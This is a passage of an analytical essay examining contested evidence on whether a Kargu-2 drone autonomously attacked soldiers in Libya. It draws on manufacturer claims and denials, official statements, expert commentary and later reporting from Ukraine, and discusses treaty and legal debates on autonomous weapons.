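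## Evidence about the drone, and the experts who urged caution

STM was advertising the Kargu two years before the retreat from Tripoli. MilitaryLeak's *KARGU Autonomous Rotary Wing Attack Drone* (2018) reproduces the company's text, in which STM says one soldier can operate the weapon "in both autonomous and manual modes". STM wrote that the drone could respond to fixed or moving targets, "i.e. vehicle, person etc.", using image processing and machine learning (software that learns from examples what a truck or a person looks like).

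The text leaves open whether the operator or the software picks the target. Software that recognises a person may only mark him on the operator's screen, or it may also steer the drone into him. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) describes a slightly more specific STM promotional video from April 2018, in which the company promised that the drone could "fire-and-forget through entry of the target coordinates". An operator who enters coordinates has chosen where the drone will strike. But the video also appears to show the drone recognising a parked pick-up truck before hitting it.

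On this evidence, a Kargu could probably recognise a target and finish an attack without human help. It is less clear whether the drone could search an area and choose somebody to attack. Advertisements also can't show what a crew in Libya did.

### STM's denial

In June 2021 STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, told Nikkei Asia that the drone could not select a target and attack "unless an operator pushes the button". The EurAsian Times, relaying the interview, reported that the operator could also cancel the attack at any time before the drone struck. Güleryüz said the drone used autonomous technology to navigate and to tell people, animals and vehicles apart. Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* carried a similar denial in July. A company spokesperson later called the Panel's information "speculative, unverified".

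STM also changed its sales material. A newer brochure, *Tactical Mini UAV Systems*, describes the strike as "fully performed by the operator". In a July 2021 announcement about exports, STM said the Kargu's autonomy was for "navigational purposes only". Yet the brochure still lists an automatic target recognition system. It also lists a seeker that works with the Kargu, homes in on radio transmissions and has an "Automatic Target Selection Capability". That capability goes beyond navigation, although the seeker looks for transmitters rather than people.

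Bode and Watts concluded that STM had most likely changed its description of the drone and not the drone itself, probably because of the UN report. They inferred this from the wording and its timing, without examining any software, but it is the most likely explanation. STM had a commercial interest in both descriptions. In 2018 it was selling something new, and by mid-2021 it was announcing exports while newspapers called its product a killer robot. If the drone stayed the same, Güleryüz's claim that it could not attack on its own is much less convincing, though his claim that nobody had used it that way could still be true.

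Turkish officials partly disagreed with the company and with each other. Ismail Demir, the procurement chief, conceded that "technologically, we can put this capability on the field", according to TurDef, but said Turkish forces never attacked a target they had not fully identified. He also said people controlled navigation, which STM described as autonomous. Anonymous Turkish military sources told Al-Monitor that the drones flew themselves to the target area, where operators on the ground decided whether to strike.

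The same sources confirmed that Kargu-2s had been used in Libya multiple times. This admission deserves more weight than their denial. Sending the drone to Libya broke the arms embargo, so Turkish officers had little to gain by saying it had flown there, but good reason to deny that it chose its own targets.

### Telling the two modes apart

The Kargu-2 looks the same whether or not someone is steering it, so a fighter watching one dive at his truck could not have known which mode it was in. Sauer wrote that handing target selection to a machine may eventually come down to "clicking a check box in a user interface". Even an intact drone might not reveal whether it had chosen its own target. According to *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, an analysis from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, examining a weapon's insides will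 not always show what it can do.

A writer on the French military site Theatrum Belli could not see how anyone without equipment to intercept the drones' radio traffic could call them fully autonomous. Intercepts would help, but radio silence during the final dive would not show who had chosen the target, and a live video link would not prove human control, because an operator can watch while software chooses the target.

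Other weapons were hitting the same troops. Barrie, Ebert and colleagues (2021) recorded armed drones and loitering munitions attacking Haftar's retreating soldiers and supply columns by June 2020. Their study for the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank, *Armed uninhabited aerial vehicles and the challenges of autonomy*, describes the Kargu-2's use only as "reported". It also describes TB2s attacking Pantsir air-defence systems during the siege of the al-Watiya air base, where reports at the time put Pantsir losses as high as ten. Bode and Watts wrote that a Kargu-2 had also struck a Pantsir.

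Of the two Turkish drones, the Kargu-2 can fly for about half an hour, so its crew had to launch it fairly near the target, while the TB2 can stay up for 27 hours. If a truck burnt out far behind the front, a TB2 is therefore more likely to have hit it than a Kargu-2. Trucks closer to the fighting were also within range of howitzers and rocket launchers.

Bode and Watts favour a treaty and produced their study with Article 36, a member of the campaign. They still judged it unclear whether anyone had used the Kargu-2 in an autonomous mode in Libya, so some supporters of new rules also had doubts about the incident.

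### Kallenborn, McDonald and Franke

Zachary Kallenborn questioned headlines that his own Bulletin article had helped to start. He told The New York Times it was clear that the drone had been used in the conflict, but not whether it had selected its own target or harmed anyone while acting autonomously. He said the UN report "heavily implies, but does not state, that it did". The newspaper paraphrased him more firmly, as saying the report suggested that an AI weapon had, for the first time, operated autonomously to find and attack humans.

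In George Mason University's *Autonomous weapons aren't science fiction* (2021), Kallenborn said Libya showed that groups like the campaign "aren't talking science fiction" and that their concerns were real. He also worried about mistakes, and told The Verge, in the article that Rešlová reprinted, that changing a single pixel can radically alter an image-recognition system's output. But he opposed a broad ban because autonomous weapons were too hard to define, and he did not think Libya was a particularly clear example of their use. The university's writer ignored that caution and opened with a drone that "autonomously attacked soldiers".

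Kallenborn overstated the evidence when he said "we know the weapon can" attack people autonomously, because public knowledge of that ability came mainly from STM's own advertising.

Jack McDonald told The Verge it was sensible to regard the Kargu-2 as "open to being used in an autonomous way", but added: "But we don't necessarily know if it was." He and Kallenborn disagreed less than the coverage suggested. Both accepted that the drone could be used autonomously and that nobody had proved it was, but Kallenborn put more trust in what the Panel implied. McDonald had the better case, because the Panel never explained how it knew what the weapons were programmed to do.

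Ulrike Franke, of the European Council on Foreign Relations, wrote on Twitter that she was "still unclear on why this is the news that has gotten so much traction", according to Connecticut Public's *A Military Drone With A Mind Of Its Own*. She told The New York Times that people should certainly talk more about autonomy in weapons, but that Libya did not look like a groundbreaking moment. Several manufacturers already claimed that their loitering munitions could act autonomously, and the UN report did not specify how much control the operators had kept. In Utrecht University's summary of her view, what was new was the UN's label for these weapons.

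Franke was right about the missing facts, but her point that loitering munitions were not new is less convincing. The Harpy, for example, homes in on radars. A camera-guided drone that chose a person to attack would be a large step beyond that, and the earlier wars she had in mind do not show that anyone had already used one.

Strict definitions also explain some of the experts' calm. Barrie and colleagues define a lethal autonomous weapons system as one that can locate and categorise legitimate targets, and call off an attack that would cause disproportionate civilian casualties. A quadcopter that dived at anything it classified as a person would not meet that definition, although it would fit the Red Cross's description of an autonomous weapon. In a December 2021 study that covered the fighting in Libya, they still wrote of weapons that might "one day" be autonomous.

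### Is a first kill the right thing to look for?

Like Franke, Frank Sauer was not surprised. He pointed out that defensive systems had been selecting and shooting down incoming missiles and shells for decades without a person choosing each target. He argued that almost any weapon could acquire the same ability, so rules based on sorting weapons into autonomous and non-autonomous ones would not work. In his view, governments should instead decide which steps of an attack a person must perform, and in what circumstances.

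Sauer used the press story to introduce a case for binding international law, including limits on where and for how long machines may select targets. He did not specifically discuss a first killing, but on his approach the date of one would matter little. His lack of surprise did not count against the campaign, because rules were overdue if the technology had been around for years.

Hitoshi Nasu, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, criticised the press debate in *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), published by the Lieber Institute. He called the argument over the first death caused by an autonomous robot "misguided" from a humanitarian point of view. He thought people should ask whether the drone could comply with the laws of war and whether its users had employed it lawfully.

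The drone would have to tell fighters from civilians, and Nasu thought software trained on uniforms might help. In a civil war, though, many fighters wear ordinary clothes. A commander could avoid most of the problem by sending the drone only where civilians were unlikely to be.

Surrender and injury are harder to deal with. The law protects fighters who give up or are too badly hurt to fight. Software might detect that a man had dropped his rifle, but it could easily miss an internal injury, and some wounded men cannot throw their weapons away. Nasu said the issue might have been relevant in Libya, where the targets were retreating. A commander who used a drone knowing that it could not avoid attacking such people might in effect be giving an illegal order to take no prisoners.

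Nasu's questions would be worth asking about any such attack, whether or not it was the first. But investigators could not answer them for Libya without knowing which mode the crew had used. If an operator watched the video and pressed the button, the operator was responsible for any failure to spare a surrendering man.

### Nasu's case against a treaty

In the same article, Nasu responded to the campaign's main demand. He wrote that international law already forbids weapons that cannot distinguish fighters from civilians, and that commanders remain accountable for whatever they deploy. He did not think the law needed a human decision at the moment of each strike. Long-range artillery already kills people its gunners never see, and he challenged opponents of autonomous weapons to explain why a more selective machine would be less humane.

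He also doubted that a ban would last. He argued that weapons treaties work only when states share a political interest in them and the weapon's drawbacks outweigh its military value. That is hard to judge while a technology is new. He expected rules driven by fear of the unknown to be "short-lived and unsuccessful".

The Geneva talks that December supported Nasu's doubts about shared interest. The pre-emptive ban on blinding lasers counts against the rest of his argument, though he could reply that states had less to lose by giving up those weapons. His comparison with artillery is also weaker than it looks, because a gunner chooses where and when the shells will land and the user of an autonomous weapon doesn't make that choice.

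### Acting without proof

UNIDIR drew a different lesson from the missing evidence in its analysis, which Defense One (2021) also published that June. On whether the world had crossed a threshold in Libya, it wrote, "It's impossible to say. And that's exactly the point." If the Kargu-2 could carry out every step of an attack and tell targets apart by subtle features, it would fit most definitions of an autonomous weapon. If it only locked onto an object and followed it, it was closer to a heat-seeking missile. UNIDIR guessed that the drone was somewhere in between.

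UNIDIR expected many more weapons of this kind, and argued that governments should decide before the Review Conference how to test and verify them. It also argued that a contractor's boasts about artificial intelligence are often about as unreliable as a malign government's assurances that a human is in control.

This is a good reason to work on verification whatever happened in Libya, but other parts of the analysis depend on those events. UNIDIR called the drone's use there "proof" that armies will deploy such technology before it is reliable. But if the Turkish sources were right that operators ordered every strike, the crews were not relying on the least dependable part of the software. UNIDIR also said the drones would have failed "constantly" in such surroundings, but it cited no test of a Kargu-2.

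World Politics Review's *The Campaign to Ban 'Killer Robots' Just Got a Boost* acknowledged that the coverage might seem overblown, since the Panel was writing about embargo violations. But it called the episode a "watershed moment" in building a norm against killer robots and predicted that it would spur work on a treaty.

The treaty did not follow in 2021, but there is some evidence that the episode strengthened a norm. According to Bode and Watts, STM no longer thought it appropriate to call its drone autonomous after the publicity. The episode was not the only influence, since 62 per cent of respondents to a survey commissioned by the campaign had opposed autonomous weapons before the story broke. And if STM changed only its brochures, the norm has not made the drone any safer.

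### Ukraine and other later evidence

Later wars have left far more physical evidence of drone attacks, but this evidence does not always show whether a person or the weapon chose the targets. In the autumn of 2020 Azerbaijan used several kinds of loitering munition against Armenia, and Barrie and colleagues list the Kargu among its weapons. Open-source researchers documented destroyed Armenian tanks, artillery and radars. Bode and Watts could not tell from these records which loitering munition had made a particular strike, or say with certainty whether the weapons had used autonomous targeting.

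They also studied the war in Ukraine, where loitering munitions were increasingly used in populated areas, and this gave them a clearer picture of the danger to civilians than Libya had. In April 2023, they found that most manufacturers still required a person to approve each target, although many of the weapons appeared to have a latent ability to attack without one. They found references to artificial intelligence for only two of the 24 models in their catalogue, the Kargu-2 and Russia's Lancet-3. Their research covers only the first fourteen months of the full-scale war, so it cannot show whether autonomous attacks on people became better documented in Ukraine in 2025 and 2026.

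In July 2025 STM (2025) released footage of six Kargu drones flying in formation and making a coordinated attack on designated targets. Its current product page, STM's *KARGU*, advertises swarms that use deep learning, a form of machine learning, to recognise and track objects, and that share out tasks and rank targets. The page still includes the line that the operator fully performs the strike. The company again advertises much of what it played down in 2021, but a staged demonstration does not show how soldiers use the drone in war, and the 2025 software may be very different from the version sent to Libya.

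Proof that a drone in Ukraine had picked out and killed a soldier by itself would matter a great deal to the treaty debate, because campaigners would have a documented case and would no longer need the Libyan one. It would also make it more plausible that a crew in Libya had been willing to let a drone do the same, but it could not show which mode that crew selected in 2020.
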